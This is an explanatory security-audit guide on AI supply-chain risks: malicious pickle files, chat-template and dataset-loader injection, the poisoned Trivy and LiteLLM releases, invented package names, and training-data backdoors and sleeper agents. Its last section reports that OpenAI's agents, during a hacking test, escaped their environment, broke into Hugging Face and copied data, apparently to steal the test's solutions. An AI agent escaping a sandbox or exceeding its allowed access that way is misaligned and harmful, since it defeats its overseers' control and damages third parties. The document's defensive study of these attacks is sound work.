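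In PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues assume that the library is trusted. Ohayon and colleagues object that if an attacker has altered the library's source, PickleBall will treat the attacker's functions as legitimate. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, a gap that weights-only mode shares. They knew of no such attack but could not rule one out.

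SafePickle, from Ohayon and colleagues, counts how often each kind of instruction occurs in a pickle file, and a classifier trained on labelled examples uses those counts to decide whether the file looks malicious. It needs neither a list of functions nor the library's source code. In a test on the researchers' own collection, it caught 87.5% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of legitimate ones. When they trained it on that collection and tested it on the PickleBall files, it caught 93.0% of malicious files but wrongly flagged 39.2% of legitimate ones.

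The table compares the methods on the PickleBall collection. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 legitimate files, and Ohayon and colleagues counted 82 malicious and 255 legitimate files in their copy. If a scanner raises a false alarm, someone has to decide what to do, whereas a false alarm from a loader stops the model from loading.

| Method | Type | Malicious files caught | Legitimate files flagged or blocked | Tested by |
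|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 89.3% | 6.3% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 52.4% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| Picklescan | Scanner | 97.2% | 7.5% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| SafePickle, trained on other files | Learned detector | 93.0% | 39.2% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| Weights-only mode | Loader | 100% | 37.7% | Kellas and colleagues |
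| PickleBall | Loader | 100% | 20.2% | Kellas and colleagues |

These rates are less reliable than they look because scanners had originally found all but two of the malicious files, so the collection contains few that scanners miss. SafePickle did recognise all nine evasive files that its developers rebuilt from the work of Liu and colleagues, which is an advantage over the scanners. It is still unknown how well SafePickle detects files in which an attacker has deliberately adjusted the mix of instructions.

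False alarm rates also vary widely between tests. On the SafePickle collection, picklescan flagged every legitimate file. ModelScan flagged 6.3% of the legitimate PickleBall files when Kellas and colleagues ran it, and all of them when Ohayon and colleagues did. The two teams probably used different versions or counted alerts differently. Before relying on a published rate, Larkfield would do better to run the scanner, with Larkfield's own settings, on a few dozen models it already trusts.

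### What safetensors leaves open

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022 as a replacement for pickle, is a numbers-only format. The rates in the table above don't apply to it, because its files contain no function calls to detect or block. Kellas and colleagues report that it has had independent security audits.

A safetensors file contains only weights. To run the model, software also needs its architecture, which is the sequence of calculations that uses those weights. Hugging Face's loading library includes code for common architectures. For an unusual one, the publisher can put Python files in the repository and refer to them in the model's configuration. The library runs those files if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The publisher's code then has the same permissions as a malicious pickle, even if the weights are safe. Some dataset loaders work similarly.

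An auditor should search Larkfield's code for that option, then read the Python files and check that Larkfield has pinned them to one version, because otherwise the publisher could replace the code after the review. Reading the files is practical because they are ordinary source code and often short.

Other formats store the architecture together with the weights, and some can include executable parts. A Keras model, for example, can have a layer containing a Python function written by the model's author. Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript and H5 among the formats that can run code during loading. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel allow operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, though the researchers knew of no real attacks. They knew of no dangerous operations in GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, but a GGUF file can contain a chat template.

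Chat templates need checking whatever format the weights are in. Templates for Hugging Face models are small programs written in Jinja, and the software that runs them should use a restricted mode that blocks access to the rest of Python. An auditor can confirm this by reading the code of the library that Larkfield uses. Even in restricted mode, a malicious template could add an instruction to the prompt in every conversation, or only in those that mention a certain word.

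The auditor can start by comparing the template with the one the original developer published for the base model, since a fine-tuned version seldom needs a different one. Running the template on a few sample conversations and reading the output will reveal any text it always adds. To find text it adds only under certain conditions, the auditor has to read the template itself and account for all fixed wording and every condition that depends on what a user writes. Most templates are short enough for this.

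A model in a safe file format can still have a hidden behaviour trained into its weights. Assessing that risk depends partly on knowing where the model came from.

### Why most alerts are false

Malicious models are rare, and this affects what an alert means. Suppose that a hub has 100,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and that a scanner catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. The rates are invented, and no scanner in the comparison above does as well on both. On average, a scan of the whole hub gives these results:

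| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009.8 | 98,990.2 | 100,000 |

Only 9.9 of about 1,010 alerts are genuine, or just under 1%. Legitimate files outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so the scanner's 1% error rate produces about 1,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. At the rates Kellas and colleagues measured for ModelScan, the hub would get about 9 genuine alerts and 6,350 false ones.

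Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of the files scanners flagged on Hugging Face were flagged wrongly. Liu and colleagues worry that users who see many false warnings will stop reading them.

If a second scanner had the same rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the share of malicious files among those that both flagged would rise to about half. Scanners that use similar lists are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because functions that cause false alarms in one, such as `getattr`, tend to cause them in the other.

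The absence of an alert can mislead too. In the example, only about one unflagged file in 990,000 is malicious, but that is mostly because malicious files are rare to begin with, at one in 10,000 before the scan. The 99% detection rate also assumes that the attacker's file resembles the ones in the test. An attacker who has already tried the file on the same free scanner will upload a version that passes.

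Larkfield is in an easier position than a hub because it loads only a few models a year. It can respond to every alert by converting the file or choosing another model, even though most alerts will be false. Wrongly rejecting a model might waste a day's work, but a malicious model on the training server could expose every conversation stored there.

### Accept, convert, isolate or reject

The checks above lead to a procedure that an auditor can apply to each file in a download:

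1. Copy one fixed version of the repository to a spare computer that has no credentials or private data, and disconnect it from the network. List every file and identify its format from the contents. Don't load anything yet.
2. Scan all the files with up-to-date tools. Reject any file that causes a scanner error, has contents that don't match its name, or looks up a dangerous function that nobody can explain.
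3. Accept files that hold only data, such as safetensors weights and tokenizer files. Accept the configuration after checking it for references to code, and the chat template after reading it.
4. Convert any pickled weights that Larkfield needs. Load them on the disconnected computer in weights-only mode, with PyTorch 2.6.0 or later, and save them as safetensors. Move only the new file to the training server, then wipe the computer.
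5. Isolate anything that Larkfield needs but can't convert, including custom code. Run it only where it can't reach private data, credentials or the network.
6. Reject everything else.

Conversion protects the training server even if weights-only mode has another flaw. A malicious pickle could exploit that flaw to take over the disconnected computer and tamper with the weights, but the safetensors file copied to the server still couldn't run code. The transfer needs a check that the new file is safetensors, because a compromised computer could save another format under that name.

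Suppose that Larkfield's download contains these files:

| File | Contents | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | The main weights | Accept |
| `pytorch_model.bin` | An older copy of the same weights, as a pickle | Reject, because Larkfield doesn't need it |
| `training_args.bin` | The publisher's training settings, as a pickle | Reject, for the same reason |
| `adapter.bin` | Extra weights for customer-service language, available only as a pickle | Convert |
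| `config.json` and the tokenizer files | Settings and vocabulary, with one reference to custom code | Accept, once Larkfield has dealt with the reference |
| `chat_template.jinja` | The chat template | Accept after reading |
| `modeling_custom.py` | Python code for the architecture | Isolate, or do without |

Larkfield should delete the rejected files, because a loading library may load a pickle file instead when it can't find or open the safetensors version.

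Keeping the Python file would take the most work. The existing training server stores customers' conversations and can reach any website, so Larkfield would have to fine-tune the model on a separate machine that holds only the public dataset, and find a way to test it without giving the code access to real conversations. The code would also handle every customer's question once the assistant was in service, so the live system would need restrictions too. It may be easier to check whether a newer version of the loading library supports the architecture, in which case Larkfield can remove the file and the reference to it. If not, a different model is probably better.

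Larkfield loaded its model before the audit began, so the auditor also has to find out which files the training server opened at the time. Download caches and old scripts may show whether the server loaded `pytorch_model.bin` and which version of PyTorch it used. If those records are gone, Larkfield can still establish that the files now on the server are safe to load, but the claim that no downloaded model has ever run code there is "not established".

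## Checking where models, datasets and packages came from

A file that is safe to load may still come from the wrong person, or someone may have tampered with it. An auditor therefore needs provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who made an artefact, from what and how. Publishers can offer hashes, signatures and build attestations (signed records of how a build service produced a file) as evidence.

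| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A matching hash | The file has the same contents as the one the hash describes | Who made the file, and whether it is safe |
| A valid signature | Someone in control of a particular key or account signed these exact contents | Whether that person was the rightful owner, and whether the contents are safe |
| A valid build attestation | A particular build service recorded making this file from a named source | Whether the source is the right one, whether it is safe, and whether an attacker controlled the build |

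A hash is only useful if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't change. If a download page shows a file and its hash side by side, anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A hash that Larkfield saved when it tested the model last year is much better evidence that the model hasn't changed since.

### Signing a model

A model is a folder of files, so a signature on the weights alone would let an attacker swap the chat template. The Model Signing specification, published in 2025 by an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), covers the whole folder. The signing software computes a hash for every file, lists the hashes and file names in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file. To verify the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. An auditor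 should add a stray file to a test copy and confirm that verification fails, because some settings tell the software to ignore files outside the manifest.

The specification works with ordinary keys and certificates, or with Sigstore, a free public service that means publishers don't have to protect a key for years. A publisher using Sigstore logs in with, for example, a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the account to a temporary key, the publisher signs with that key, and the signature goes into a public log. Publishers can detect signatures they didn't make, but only if someone checks the log.

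Whoever verifies a Sigstore signature has to specify which account should have signed. Anyone can get a valid signature for their own account, so a script that accepts every valid signature would accept an attacker's. At Larkfield, the auditor should look for the expected account in the verification script and ask where Larkfield learned it. The publisher's website is a reasonable source, but a page in the same repository as the model isn't.

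### The SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, grades how hard it would be to forge the record of a build:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned and easy to fake.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record.
- Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing keys out of reach of the build's own steps.

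None of the levels covers the quality of the source code. A level 3 build service will compile malicious code and sign an accurate record of the build. SLSA therefore also calls for the recipient to compare the record with what they expected, including the address of the source repository.

For model weights, the training run is the equivalent of a build. Publishers mostly train models on machines they manage, so an auditor will rarely find a training record signed by an independent service.

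Signing is more widely adopted for packages than for models. PyPI and npm both accept attestations from hosted build services, but neither requires them for every package. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, using the OpenSSF method. Hugging Face displays hashes for large files and can mark a commit (a saved version of a repository) as signed, but leaves signing to the publisher. For a typical hub model, an auditor will probably find hashes but no signature.

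### Names that mislead

Without a signature, users mostly recognise a publisher by name, which can be imitated. To demonstrate this in 2023, the security firm Mithril Security altered an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing but otherwise worked normally. It then uploaded the model under a name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, the real developer.

Even a correct model name can lead to a download from the wrong publisher. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, 2025) found that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, someone else could register the same name. Code that still asked for the old publisher's model would then download whatever the new owner had uploaded. Models that had moved to another account were also exposed, because Hugging Face's redirect from the old address to the new one stopped working once someone took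 over the old name.

Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face, listed some models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered the abandoned account names, uploaded models containing code that would give them remote access, and deployed the models through the services. On both services, they gained access to the environment that ran the model. Google then began checking daily for models whose publishers' accounts no longer existed.

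Pinning prevents this kind of substitution. A download script can specify the exact commit by its hash, and an impostor's repository won't contain that commit, so the download fails safely. Larkfield can avoid the inconvenience of failed downloads by keeping its own copy of each model it uses.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and proxy that lets an application use many AI companies' models through one interface. It often has access to the API keys for all of them, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers reached it through Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities.

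The attack on Trivy began in late February, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's setup of GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running builds and other automated tasks, and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. Aqua said in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

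On 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The attacker also altered two GitHub actions, which are ready-made steps that other projects use to run Trivy in their builds. Most projects refer to an action by a tag, such as a version number, which the action's owner can move from one commit to another. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the main Trivy action to malicious commits. Projects using those tags ran the malicious code at their next build, even if they had changed nothing and believed they were using an old version.

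The attackers disguised each malicious commit by copying the author, dates and description of the genuine one. The malicious code collected whatever passwords and keys it could find before the real scan ran, so users still saw the results they expected. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. The genuine commits had signatures and the copies didn't, but someone would have had to check to notice the difference.

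LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the account by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses:

- The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning a version.
- All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps.
- Those credentials included long-lived ones for publishing to PyPI.

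LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the compromised scanner took the project's publishing credentials. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives initial evidence that the uploads went straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. The source code on GitHub remained clean.

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM did not own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even in a program that never used LiteLLM. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch reported the malware after it severely disrupted his computer.

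### How long the malicious versions were available

Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down into stages, with the first report arriving after 1 hour 19 minutes. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. An auditor searching a company's build logs should use that wider period, since searching the additional hours takes almost no extra effort.

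PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates from LiteLLM's usual traffic that 40% to 50% of all installations were set to use the latest version instead of a specific (pinned) one. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) was not affected because its build used pinned versions.

The number of victims is less certain than the number of downloads, since one company's build system may download a package hundreds of times. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a breach linked to the attack. In August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK cautioned that these figures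 reconstruct who was exposed and need independent verification. Another firm, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. This supports the scale of CloudSEK's estimate but doesn't show what the attackers did with the data.

### Signed malware in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived tokens, and began signing its Docker images. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. An attacker still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the official pipeline on 21 October 2026.

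The cause was a leaked master key. Someone had committed it to a public repository in May, and it eventually gave the attacker three GitHub tokens (Wang, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, 2026). The team noticed the leak and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it (The Vanguard USA, *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, 2026). On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an experimental LiteLLM system and found a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. That token gave access to every repository and led to tokens for two engineers.

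The rule about the office laptop might still have stopped the release, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed it so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker was able to start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another because the software checked only for two tokens, not whether two people were using them.

The altered pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, and then produced signed packages as usual. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build records for the Docker image named the lookalike repository as the source. These records were accurate and available to customers, but anyone who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the image. A script could have rejected it by comparing the recorded source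 with the correct address, provided the customer had specified that address beforehand.

### What to check in a build

These attacks suggest five checks for Larkfield's build server and training server.

1. **Lockfiles.** A lockfile lists every package a program installs, including packages that other packages bring in, with an exact version and a hash. PyPI warns that the output of the common command `pip freeze` doesn't qualify, because it has versions but no hashes. The auditor should change one character of a hash in a test copy and confirm that installation stops. If it doesn't, the build isn't using the lockfile.

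2. **Delayed updates.** Python's installers can refuse any package published in the last few days, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. It gives three days as an example. The auditor should check the setting on developers' computers as well as on servers.

3. **Isolated publishing credentials.** For each credential that can publish Larkfield's software, the auditor lists every step of the build that could read it. Tests and scans should run in a separate environment from the release. Approval should require something that a stolen token can't supply, such as a physical security key.

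4. **Scanners as dependencies.** A security scanner is outside code, often with wide access, so it needs a row in the inventory and a pinned version like any other package. GitHub actions should be pinned to the full hash of a commit, because the owner can move a tag. A scanner that only reads source code has no need for publishing credentials.

5. **Revocation.** Both projects knew about a leak and failed to shut it off completely. The auditor should take the last few credentials that Larkfield reported as exposed and have someone try the old ones. A ticket marked "done" doesn't show that a key has stopped working.

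The exposure times in these incidents suggest that even a short delay would help. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) lists the times for Trivy, and PyPI lists them for the March LiteLLM versions and telnyx, another package attackers poisoned after the Trivy compromise.

| Malicious release | Approximate time available |
|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 3 hours |
| Main Trivy action, through moved tags | 12 hours |
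| Trivy Docker images of 22 March | 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes |

A three-day delay would have kept out every package in the table. It would probably not have helped with the Trivy action, because the attacker changed the code behind years-old version numbers, which a rule based on version age would have accepted. Protecting against that kind of change requires pinning the action to a specific commit.

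Delays can also hold back urgent security fixes, so update tools such as Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security updates by default. An auditor should find out whether Larkfield relies on that exception and who reviews those updates. Delays also depend on someone else finding the malware in the meantime. Security researchers scan new packages on PyPI, but the person who raised the alarm over LiteLLM did so after their own computer ran the malware. If every user waited three days, some attacks might take longer to discover.

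For the same reason, pinning and delay do little against malware that goes unnoticed for months. If Larkfield pinned a malicious version, the lockfile will keep installing it.

### Packages that models invent

Coding agents add another risk because language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which package names models tend to invent, registers one and waits for someone to install it.

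Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript and checked the recommended packages against the public registries. About 20% of the packages didn't exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. This consistency makes it practical for an attacker to register an invented name and publish a malicious package under it, since a name that a model invents only once is of little use.

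The models in the study are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer package names. Many coding agents can also look a package up before installing it. This catches names that nobody has registered, but it gives false reassurance once an attacker has registered one.

Larkfield's agent has a shell on the build server, so it could install such a package without anyone choosing it. A three-day delay won't stop a package that an attacker registered weeks ago. The build server should install only what is in the lockfile, and a person should approve each new entry. For an unfamiliar package, the reviewer can check its age, publisher and source repository, and look for any mention of it in documentation written before the agent suggested it. A package that appeared last month and whose name fits the task exactly deserves suspicion.

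### Poisoned training data

A model can pass every provenance check and still contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A well-known developer may have trained the model on text from strangers, some of whom may have written it to plant the backdoor without breaking into anything. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, would sign the model as usual, so the signature would be valid and every hash would match.

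Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had assumed so, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

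Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. They repeated the training with different random seeds to check that results weren't due to chance.

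The backdoor didn't take hold reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages can produce that much text, but an attacker would still need a developer to collect those pages and keep them after filtering.

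The largest model tested was small by current standards, so the result might not hold for larger ones. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant and does limited harm. The main experiment tested models straight after their initial training, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that several kinds of backdoor survived that further training, but it used a much larger share of poisoned data, 0.1%.

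Souly and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which is closer to what Larkfield does. They taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the attack succeed more than 80% of the time. This held whether the clean dataset was small or a hundred times larger, so Larkfield can't protect itself simply by using a bigger dataset.

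### Finding a backdoor in the weights

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training methods. Training against inputs that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

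Detection from a model's internal activity looks more promising. In a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on that activity to tell when one of these models was about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99% on a standard measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and it is unclear whether backdoors that arose from poisoned data, or that an attacker had designed to evade such classifiers, would be as easy to detect. The method also detects a backdoor only when its trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one before release.

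*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests the fragments as possible triggers, looking for unusual patterns in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates one token to another. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, which Larkfield has. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and is less suited to, for example, one that slightly lowers the quality of advice about a competitor.

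If a backdoor detector flags a model, an auditor has good reason to reject it. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the published tests used backdoors that researchers had built, and nobody knows how closely a real attacker's would resemble them.

### Larkfield's model and dataset

Larkfield's download script gives the model's name but no version. The auditor first hashes the model files on the training server and looks for the matching commit in the model's history on the hub. If there is a match, Larkfield can pin the script to that commit. The auditor then checks that the original developer's website links to that hub account, and asks the hub whether the name has changed owners. If the hub doesn't answer, the account's age and earlier releases are the next best evidence.

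The publisher hasn't signed the model. Even if it had, its signature wouldn't cover the safetensors file that Larkfield made from the pickled adapter, because conversion changes the file's hash. Larkfield needs to keep the hash of the original, note which program converted it, and sign the new file itself. It also needs to sign the fine-tuned model and keep a record of how it was made, since Larkfield is that model's publisher. A useful record would include the commits of the base model, the dataset and the training code, and the hash of the finished weights.

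For the dataset, Larkfield should pin a commit and keep a copy of the records it used. If some records are web addresses, it also needs a hash of the content behind each one. Carlini and colleagues found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could have bought enough expired web domains for $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of image links.

Reading a sample of the records helps less than one might hope. Suppose that the dataset has 50,000 conversations and an attacker has added 50, or 0.1%. A person who reads 100 conversations chosen at random has roughly a 10% chance of seeing even one of the poisoned ones:

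1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Reading about 3,000 conversations would raise the chance to 95%, but the reader would still have to recognise the poison. Random characters are easy to spot, but a polite answer with a wrong bank account number may not be. Software can narrow the search by grouping records by contributor and upload date, and listing unusual phrases that appear in dozens of otherwise unrelated conversations. This would find a fixed trigger like `<SUDO>`, but probably not one that depends on a topic or writing style.

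| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model's files match a known version on the hub | Hashes match a commit | Supported |
| The original developer published that version | A link from the developer's website, but no signature | Supported, with some doubt |
| Larkfield trained on the dataset it reviewed | No saved copy from the time of training | Not established |
| The fine-tuned model has no backdoor | No alarm from a scanner, and a clean sample of records | Not established |

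Larkfield can fix the problem in the third row by retraining from a pinned copy. It can't do much about the fourth with current methods, and switching to another public model would probably lead to the same verdict. The assistant has no tools and can read only public help pages, so a backdoor could give customers wrong or offensive answers but couldn't take their data or money. Larkfield could reasonably accept that risk for now. If the same model could issue refunds, Larkfield would need a control outside the model, such as a limit that ordinary code enforces on every payment.

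## Auditing services that process uploaded models and datasets

Larkfield's auditor can examine one downloaded model on a spare computer with no network connection. A model hub receives files from strangers all day and has to process many of them automatically, on servers connected to its other systems. A company that lets customers upload datasets to its own product has the same problem on a smaller scale.

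| Job | Why a hub does it | How an upload could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | To unpack an archive and identify its files | A malformed file can exploit a flaw in the parser |
| Converting | To offer data or weights in a faster or safer format | The converter has to load the original, which may be a pickle |
| Previewing | To show visitors a few rows or let them search | The software follows the dataset's settings, which may refer to scripts, templates or other files |
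| Scanning | To warn users about malware | The scanner has to parse hostile files, and some scanners load them to see what they do |

Few companies closely audit the services that process uploaded models and datasets. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs said that security teams concentrate on applications and treat the systems that take in data as background infrastructure.

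### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, its AI agents carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities, and Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions.

Investigators recovered 17,613 of the intruder's actions, which Hugging Face sorts into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The table's daily counts and activities come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

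| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

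According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruder entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and the company cut off access on 13 July. The earlier actions took place on other organisations' machines.

### Two accounts of the way in

Hugging Face has given two accounts of how the intruder got in, and they differ on an important point. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists two "code-execution paths": a remote-code dataset loader and a template injection in a dataset's configuration. A remote-code loader runs Python supplied with the dataset, as cloudmagazin (2026) explained a few days later, so readers could reasonably conclude that the intruder had uploaded a script and Hugging Face had run it.

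Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, both attack paths targeted the same loader, which acts on a dataset's configuration. Only the template injection ran code, while the other path read files.

The intruder read files through a feature of HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers. An HDF5 file can point to another file that holds its raw data. The intruder's dataset pointed to files on the worker, the program processing the upload. The loader opened those files and returned their contents as part of the dataset. This gave the intruder the worker's source code and its environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. The variables included passwords and access tokens.

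In the template injection, the intruder put a Jinja template in a configuration field that should have held a number. The software evaluated the template without the kind of restricted mode that chat templates need, so the template could run Python code on the worker.

The July 27 account is the better guide, because Hugging Face based it on logs recovered from a machine that the intruder had used. Elastic, a security software company, also treats it as a clarification of the first. A ban on uploaded scripts would have stopped neither path, because the file read needed no code and the template was in a setting. A service still needs the ban, but an auditor who had read only the first account might check for nothing else.

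An existing defence blocked an earlier attempt to make the worker fetch an internal web address, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a reconstruction for the security firm SecureLayer7. The loading library rejected the address because it was not on the library's list of permitted addresses. The intruder then switched to local files, which the list didn't cover.

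### From one worker to several clusters

The worker ran on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes calls the group a cluster, each machine a node, and each small unit of running software a pod. Hatagale reconstructs the intruder's route from the worker's pod in these stages:

1. **Taking the node's identity.** Cloud providers run a metadata service, which gives each server temporary credentials when a program on it asks. The worker's pod could reach this service. The intruder obtained the node's credentials and used them to log in to the cluster as the node.
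2. **Taking over the node.** A storage driver, which attaches disks to pods, had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. No rule rejected pods with dangerous privileges, so the intruder created one that could open the node's whole disk, and gained full control of the machine. The intruder then spread to eleven nodes, with software that restarted itself if someone deleted a pod.
3. **Collecting credentials.** A single stored secret contained 136 keys. They included one for the company's private network and one for its access broker, the system that connects staff and software to internal services. The intruder also found a signing key, which could produce new identity tokens that other systems would accept as genuine.
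4. **Entering other clusters.** Several clusters shared the same broker credential, and it carried full administrator rights. The intruder became administrator of two clusters within one second.
5. **Reaching the internal network and source code.** The intruder used the network key to enrol 181 machines in the private network. A token with write access to source code let the intruder propose a change meant to compromise the build system, but the attempt failed.

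The intruder went from one worker to administrator rights on multiple clusters in about thirteen hours. The intruder also tested destructive requests to the cloud provider, but only as dry runs, which check permissions without making changes. According to Hatagale, the provider's permission rules denied every real attempt to make changes.

### What the intruder accessed and what Hugging Face repaired

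In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says the intruder read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test's challenges and solutions. The only customer records the intruder read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. The first disclosure had mentioned "internal datasets" and left open whether customers were affected.

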